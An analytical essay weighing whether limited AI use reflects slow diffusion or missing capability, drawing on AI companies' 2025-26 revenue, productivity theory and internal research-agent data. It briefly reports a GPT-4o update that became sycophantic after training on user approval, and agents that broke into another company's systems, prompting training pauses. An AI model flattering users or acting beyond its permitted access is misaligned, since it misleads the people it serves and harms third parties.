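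Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues have a theory, called the productivity J-curve, of why productivity can look bad during such a change. Suppose ten bookkeepers produce 100 sets of accounts a month. For a year they spend a fifth of their time writing down their unwritten rules and learning to use AI, and output falls to 80. Measured productivity drops 20%, because the new procedures are not counted as output. Later the same ten people produce 130 sets, and the whole increase is counted as a productivity gain, although part of it is a return on the earlier work. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

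Microsoft's *AI at work redesign first then AI just works* presents the J-curve, in which productivity falls before it rises, as the theory behind the claim that organisations, not models, are holding AI back. But during the dip, a firm that is investing wisely looks the same as one that is wasting a fifth of its time on a tool that will never work, so low productivity in the first years is consistent with both slow diffusion and missing capability.

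The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies than by leading in a few new industries. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it spread machine tools and standardised production widely, even though Germany was ahead in chemicals. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on his work when they discuss China. They thought China's models were at most 6 to 12 months behind America's in 2025, but that the country was much further behind in cloud computing, digitisation and training workers.

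Comparisons between countries are useful because they hold the technology roughly constant. If two countries can buy the same machines and one gets far more out of them, the machines don't explain the difference. Such a difference is strong evidence that diffusion varies and matters, but it doesn't show how much more either country would get from a better machine.

Limited use can reflect missing capability. Steam engines were rare in 1750 because they couldn't yet do most jobs. According to *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, the first practical steam engine, in 1712, could pump water out of mines but was poorly suited to turning machinery. It burned so much fuel that it paid mainly where coal was cheap, and it was far too heavy to move a vehicle. Steam transport took about another century, mostly because inventors had to build better engines.

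AI may also spread faster than either technology did, because it reaches people through phones and computers they already own. It can also do some of the work of its own introduction, such as rewriting the old program in Amodei's example, whereas motors couldn't help redesign factories. A commenter on the essay argues that technologies spread slowly when they assist workers but can spread immediately when they replace workers. He had been asking artists for prices on decorative initials for his website, Gwern.net, and stopped the night image generators became good enough. But he was one person buying something nobody else depended on, and a bank would need much longer to change its bookkeeping.

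### AI revenue a year later

Patel's revenue figure was too low when he wrote it and is now badly out of date. The Anthropic figures below come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the OpenAI figures come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The first OpenAI figure is an estimate based on a report that revenue almost tripled in a year.

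| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $3.5 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |

In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year. If knowledge workers earn $20 trillion a year, the shortfall was a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude instead of Patel's four. A year later, combined revenue was $108 billion a year, and the shortfall had fallen to a factor of about 185. The combined figures are a little rough because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some.

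Revenue has probably risen further since. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, compared with the $9 billion that Anthropic gave for the end of 2025 in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Together with about $50 billion at OpenAI, that makes $130 billion, which is already near the hundreds of billions that Patel expected by 2030. (Annualised revenue usually means the latest month multiplied by twelve, so it runs ahead of what a fast-growing company has actually earned.)

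This weakens the fourth step of Patel's argument. A company whose sales grow twelvefold in a year is selling something that spreads quickly. The growth is also hard to reconcile with a forecast that adoption will take decades, though Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that reorganising work around AI takes much longer than buying it. Patel's conclusion still counts against the view that AI can already replace most knowledge workers. If Greg Brockman was right that AGI arrived with GPT-6 Astra, and if firms could adopt it as easily as Patel believes, spending should soon grow far beyond $130 billion, but three months is too short a time to tell whether it will.

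Revenue also measures what customers pay, which may be much less than the value of the work. If AI did half of all knowledge work for a hundredth of what people charge, AI companies would earn $100 billion a year, about the same as these two companies' annualized third-quarter revenue. Revenue alone therefore can't rule out that AI does half of all knowledge work, though nobody thinks it does. Patel assumes that firms would be willing to spend trillions, but he also observes that competition has kept any one company from pulling ahead for long. Companies that compete this hard can't charge close to what customers would be willing to pay. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

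A shortage of computing power may also limit use. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice for significantly more than it pays under long contracts. A company in that position may be unable to serve every customer who wants its product, so some of the shortfall in use could reflect a lack of data centres, even if the models are capable and the customers are ready.

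The cause of OpenAI's revenue growth is hard to identify because the company changed its models, products and prices at about the same time. Revenue rose 18% in the second quarter and nearly 50% in the third. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* linked the acceleration to demand for newer models and business products, while Dina also mentions steep price cuts and a bigger effort to sell agents. Unlike better products or lower prices, better models would point to abilities that had been missing before.

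Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The report's anonymous sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he loved GPT-6.2's ability to use a computer. GPT-6.2 also had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which evidently didn't guarantee sales. But one company's revenue is a poor measure of how much people use AI overall, because customers who dislike its model can buy another company's. Forlini reports that Google's newest model was gaining market share.

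There is less evidence on whether firms get more done. The coding gains that Chen and Stratton measured didn't fully appear in firms' output. Firms may not yet have reorganised how they review code, which would be slow diffusion, or agents may not yet be good enough to review code themselves, which would be missing capability. Engineers at the company that told them to double their output did so within about a year, so a determined organisation can move much faster than the factories of 1900 did.

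### Whether wide use shows high capability

Wide use doesn't prove that models have particular abilities, any more than low use proves that they lack them. Most smartphones have a keyboard that suggests the next word, and large language models also produce text by predicting the next word. Billions of people have had such a keyboard for years, but nobody thinks it is close to AGI. It is popular because it is free, needs no instructions and does no harm when it is wrong.

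ChatGPT is far more capable than a keyboard, but part of its popularity has the same causes. Most of its users pay nothing and get the smallest model of each generation. The number of users shows that the product is good enough for what people ask of it when it is free. The internal OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had almost no users.

Spending is somewhat better evidence, since people who pay presumably get something they couldn't get for free. Anthropic, which Amodei says sells mainly to companies, earned $17 billion in the same quarter that OpenAI, with its very large public audience, earned $10 billion. Revenue evidently depends more on what customers do with AI than on how many customers there are. But revenue can also come from popularity alone. OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly", and advertisers pay to reach a large audience whether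 or not the model is capable.

Wide use is most informative when mistakes have serious consequences and nobody checks the work. If thousands of firms let an AI file their tax returns unsupervised and kept doing so after the first audits, that would be strong evidence that the AI could do the job.

### Observations that would separate the two explanations

The two explanations predict different things when only one part of the situation changes:

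| What happens | If diffusion is slow | If abilities are missing |
|---|---|---|
| A better model goes into the same product at the same price | Use keeps growing at about its earlier rate | Use jumps, because tasks that used to fail now succeed |
| The product becomes easier to use, with the same model | Use jumps and stays high | People try it for the tasks that used to fail, then give up |
| A self-employed person and a large firm need the same task done | The self-employed person hands it to AI much sooner | Both go on paying people to do it |
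| A firm has cleared every legal and security hurdle and keeps the same model for two years | The share of work that it gives to AI keeps rising | The share soon levels off |
| An employee leaves a firm that already uses AI throughout | AI takes over the job | The firm hires a replacement |

Patel's podcast is an example of the third row, and it supports his view that the capability is missing for choosing clips. Amodei's comparison of start-ups with large companies is another example, and it supports slow diffusion for coding. The answer may well differ from task to task.

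The second row resembles what happened when ChatGPT began choosing a reasoning model automatically and far more people used one. The increase shows that people accepted what the product chose for them, but not that they began to give it harder work.

The first row is the most useful test and the hardest to observe, because companies usually change the model, the product and the price together. An AI company could run the test by giving a random half of its business customers the new model, keeping everything else the same, and counting the tasks that each half handed over and accepted without redoing them. The test would have to last longer than a few weeks, because a firm that discovers in March that AI can now do its payroll may not hand that work over until the following January.

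## Whether wide use helps build more capable models

Today's use of AI may also affect how capable later models become. In September 2026 Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, described a loop in which better models attract customers, growing revenue "funds further research and infrastructure", and customers' needs help guide that research. Parts of this loop clearly exist. Whether OpenAI's prediction is right depends on how much each part adds to frontier capability, and on whether that contribution requires a billion users or only a few thousand experts.

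### Money for computing power

Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and customers cover part of that. In a simplified example Amodei gave Patel, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion overall. But by then the company is spending $10 billion on the next model, so it still loses money and needs investors. In Amodei's view, a company that put all its computing power into training and served no customers couldn't raise that money.

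For a while, investors can provide far more money than customers. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81 billion, almost five times its revenue in the previous quarter. The investors were presumably counting on future customers, so their funding still depended on expected use, but it arrived before most of that use.

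Raising money this way doesn't take a billion users, as Anthropic's revenue from companies shows. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of AI that spring, notes that a software engineer running many agents can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. A company spends money to serve someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes, and recovers it only through advertising or a later subscription.

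A large audience and plenty of money don't guarantee a frontier model, either. According to the same essay, five companies could afford to build one, but three were getting little for their money. Meta had never produced a leading general-purpose model. xAI couldn't make use of one of its giant data centres and was handing it to Anthropic. Google could offer its models through Search, Android and Gmail, yet fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey preferred its model for coding. Google has since moved much closer to the leaders, but it already had an enormous audience when it was behind.

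### Serving users or training models

A chip that is running a model for customers can't train one at the same time. In another of Amodei's examples, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing power. It uses half for training and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. The company has to order computing power a year or two ahead, so it can't quickly add more if demand is higher than it expected. Amodei said that in this case "research gets squeezed".

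In his example, if demand is 20% higher than expected, serving takes $60 billion of the computing power and leaves $40 billion for training, a fifth less than planned. Revenue rises to $180 billion and profit to $80 billion, so the company can order more chips for later years. Extra use therefore slows research at first but may speed it up later.

Researchers seem to find work for almost any computing power they can get. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted experiments on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons, and the computing power used for them fell by 59% the following week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the fall. If the chips that now serve the public became available for research, researchers would probably put them to use just as quickly.

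The loss to research may still be modest. Amodei pointed out that raising training's share of computing power from 50% to 70% gives researchers only 1.4 times as much, and that each extra dollar buys less improvement than the one before. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* predicts that the shortage of computing power may slow progress in capabilities but won't stop it.

### Learning from what users do

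Companies can also train models directly on users' reactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, did this with a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), it explained the method with a simple scoring rule. The model gets 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average score for making a suggestion is

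0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above a quarter. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Training on user reactions requires heavy traffic, because each new version of the model has to learn from reactions to its own suggestions. Cursor's model was handling more than 400 million requests a day. But much of what it learned was when not to make a suggestion, which makes the editor more pleasant to use but does little for frontier capability.

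Training a model on users' approval can also teach it the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly by rewarding answers that users had given a thumbs-up. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said the new reward had helped weaken an existing one that limited flattery. Customers might likewise give more approval to a bookkeeping tool that always reported that their accounts balanced than to one that found the mistakes.

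For most purposes, a few thousand people provide enough feedback. If 10,000 people compare two kinds of answer, a company can estimate the share who prefer each kind to within about one percentage point. A hundred million comparisons would narrow that to a hundredth of a point, which hardly any decision requires. A huge audience is more useful for finding rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in a million, 2,000 testers who each have ten conversations a day will encounter it about once every 50 days. In a product with a billion conversations a day, it will occur about a thousand times a day, although someone still has to notice it.

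Transcripts of long tasks probably teach a model more than a thumbs-up does, because they show what the user wanted and where the work went wrong. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with free and individual paid accounts to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. It excluded business customers, and so lost many of the most useful transcripts of professional work.

### Turning failures into training tasks

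When a product fails at real work, developers can turn the failure into a training exercise. If a bank's accounts tool mishandles a refund paid at a different exchange rate, an engineer can write a hundred sets of accounts with similar refunds and a program that checks the totals. Developers can then use these to train a later model through reinforcement learning. One complaint is enough to create the exercise, and a million more would help engineers decide what to fix first by showing that the problem is common, but would add little to what the model learns.

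Anthropic built a test in much this way from its own researchers' work. For its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, it collected 129 moments when a researcher using Claude Code had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the researcher or the AI had chosen the better step. Opus 4.5's step was rated better 51% of the time, and the newer Mythos Preview's 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' steps were rated better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic used these moments for testing, not training, but they show how much a developer can get from a small group of expert users.

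Many training tasks don't come from users. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars spent paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and example answers. Other companies build practice versions of web browsers and office software. If models could learn the same things from ordinary users' transcripts, AI companies would have little reason to pay experts so much.

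A varied public could still suggest tasks that developers wouldn't think of. Amodei told Patel that the aim of such training is to cover a wide enough range of tasks for a model to generalise, not to teach it every skill. He recalled that GPT-1, which OpenAI trained mostly on fan fiction, generalised poorly, and that models generalised better once they learned from text across the internet. Friar similarly says that outside developers build applications for "needs we would not have identified ourselves". In both cases, the variety of uses matters more than the number of users.

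### Agents that learn on the job

Patel describes a future in which broad use would matter far more, which he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In a version Millidge suggested to him, agents do different jobs and learn from experience, and training combines their lessons into a central model in batches. For example, one agent might learn that the florist's cash withdrawals are wages, and another that the bakery sends its receipts late. At the next shop, an agent built on the combined model would ask about both.

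This kind of learning would take many more users than the other kinds, because experience in one trade teaches little about another. If there are 1,000 kinds of job and agents must work in 1,000 places to learn each one properly, they need a million workplaces. Even then, only customers who give agents real jobs are useful.

Patel expects this process to drive improvement after AGI, so his view offers little support for the claim that use is needed to reach AGI. The process also depends on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, which he thought might take another five to ten years to reach human level. Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but he also thought AI could get most of the way to his "country of geniuses" without it.

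Patel also does not expect the first company with such agents to pull far ahead, because rivals would work out how the feature worked and copy it. He notes that earlier supposed flywheels, such as people's engagement with chatbots, "have done very little" to reduce competition between AI companies.

That is good evidence that having the most users doesn't secure a lasting lead. It is weaker evidence that use doesn't help the field as a whole, because companies that learn from their users and copy their rivals can all improve without any of them pulling ahead. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* put Chinese developers roughly eight months behind the American leaders in spring 2026, despite having far fewer customers. The paper attributes this partly to their use of American models to generate training data. A company can therefore benefit from use without having many users of its own.

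### Researchers who use coding agents

AI use contributes most directly to capability when AI companies' own staff use coding agents to build the next model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some were using up to $23,000 a day by November.

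Estimates of how much this helps differ enormously, largely because they measure different things:

| 2026 | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February | Amodei's view of the total speed-up from coding models | 15–20% |
| March | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, by the median of 130 Anthropic research staff | About 4 times |
| April to June | Code that a typical Anthropic engineer added per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
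| August | Agents' working time for each workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 workdays |

Only Amodei's figure is about the overall pace of progress. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that its staff's estimates were probably somewhat too high. OpenAI doesn't expect its overall progress to keep up with its measures of agent use.

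Amdahl's law, which limited the bank engineer's gain from faster coding, explains how such different numbers can all be right. If AI makes half of the work on a research project ten times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.82

Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. By the same formula, making 22% of the work four times faster makes the whole project 1.2 times as fast, the top of Amodei's range. So his estimate and his staff's are compatible if their extra output affects only about a fifth of what determines the pace of research. His staff may also have been judging a better model than he was.

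Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. OpenAI names computing power as another limit, and its researchers still leave very little high-level planning to agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

OpenAI followed up in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

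Agents that succeed on 46% of tasks save a researcher much less than 46% of her time if she has to check every result. If she hands over ten three-hour tasks, she still does 5.4 of them herself, which takes 16.2 hours. If each check takes an hour, she spends 26.2 hours in total instead of 30 and works about 15% faster. If each check takes half an hour, she works about 40% faster. Quicker checking would therefore help her a great deal even if the agents stayed the same, though this calculation ignores any useful work in the failed attempts.

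In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated length is 33 times what OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times what Google finds. Real research is evidently much messier than METR's self-contained tasks, so benchmark gains poorly predict how much research will speed up.

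On well-defined problems, though, agents can already do strong research. Anthropic asked a group of them to study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.

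Agents can also free computing power for research. Friar reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve OpenAI's serving software and cut the cost of serving users by 20%. In Amodei's example of a company that spends $50 billion on serving, the same cut would free $10 billion, enough to increase its computing power for training by a fifth. The public gets cheaper AI as a result, but the saving came from OpenAI's internal use of the model.

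### Progress with little public use

If a growing audience were speeding up frontier research, measured capability should eventually rise faster. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its capabilities index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without built-in reasoning advanced by only 6 points a year. Training models to reason therefore made a large difference on the index, whereas the later growth of ChatGPT's audience did not change the rate. But users may have helped to pay for the computing power that sustained this rate, so its steadiness doesn't show that they had no effect.

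There is slight evidence that use inside a company matters more than public use. In *dprkay's Shortform*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, dprkay (2026) redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's models that included some unreleased ones. The data fitted well with a jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay suspects that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's own use of Mythos. However, this is one forum user's reading of a few data points, and more computing power or better ideas could have had the same effect.

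Companies also keep some of their strongest models from the public, so these models have their abilities before the public can use them. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were using Mythos Preview for their work, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic later judged Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk to release publicly without safeguards.

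On 30 November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed laws with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Amodei evidently thinks that progress inside companies needs its own limits, even though pausing releases would by itself greatly slow frontier progress if that progress depended on the public using each new model.

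The pause in public releases won't cleanly test whether wide use helps build more capable models, because Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers can also keep paying for Anthropic's existing models during the pause. If Anthropic's progress slows in 2027, the delay in training could explain it as easily as the lack of new public releases.

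The opposite happened in the summer, when some training stopped but public use continued. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Millions of people kept using both companies' products, but their requests couldn't improve the new models while that training was paused.

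### Helping to build something and being part of it

Users can help pay for a better model, but like investors, they aren't part of its capability. AI companies can also often get what users provide from other sources. Investors can supply money, paid experts can write tasks, and a company's own researchers can find many of the failures that customers would have found. What agents learned from a million workplaces would be harder to replace, but even then wide use would be the means of improving capability, and the improvement itself would be what the agents had learned.

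In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes one possible future where capabilities stall while today's AI spreads widely. It expects large changes even then, such as companies of 100 people doing the work of 1,000. Anthropic considers this future unlikely, but it is not contradictory, as it would be if the spread of AI were itself an advance in frontier capability.

The difference also affects when progress happens. People who subscribe in December 2026 may help pay for a training run in 2027. Their payments will help move the frontier only if that run produces a better model, and not until it does.
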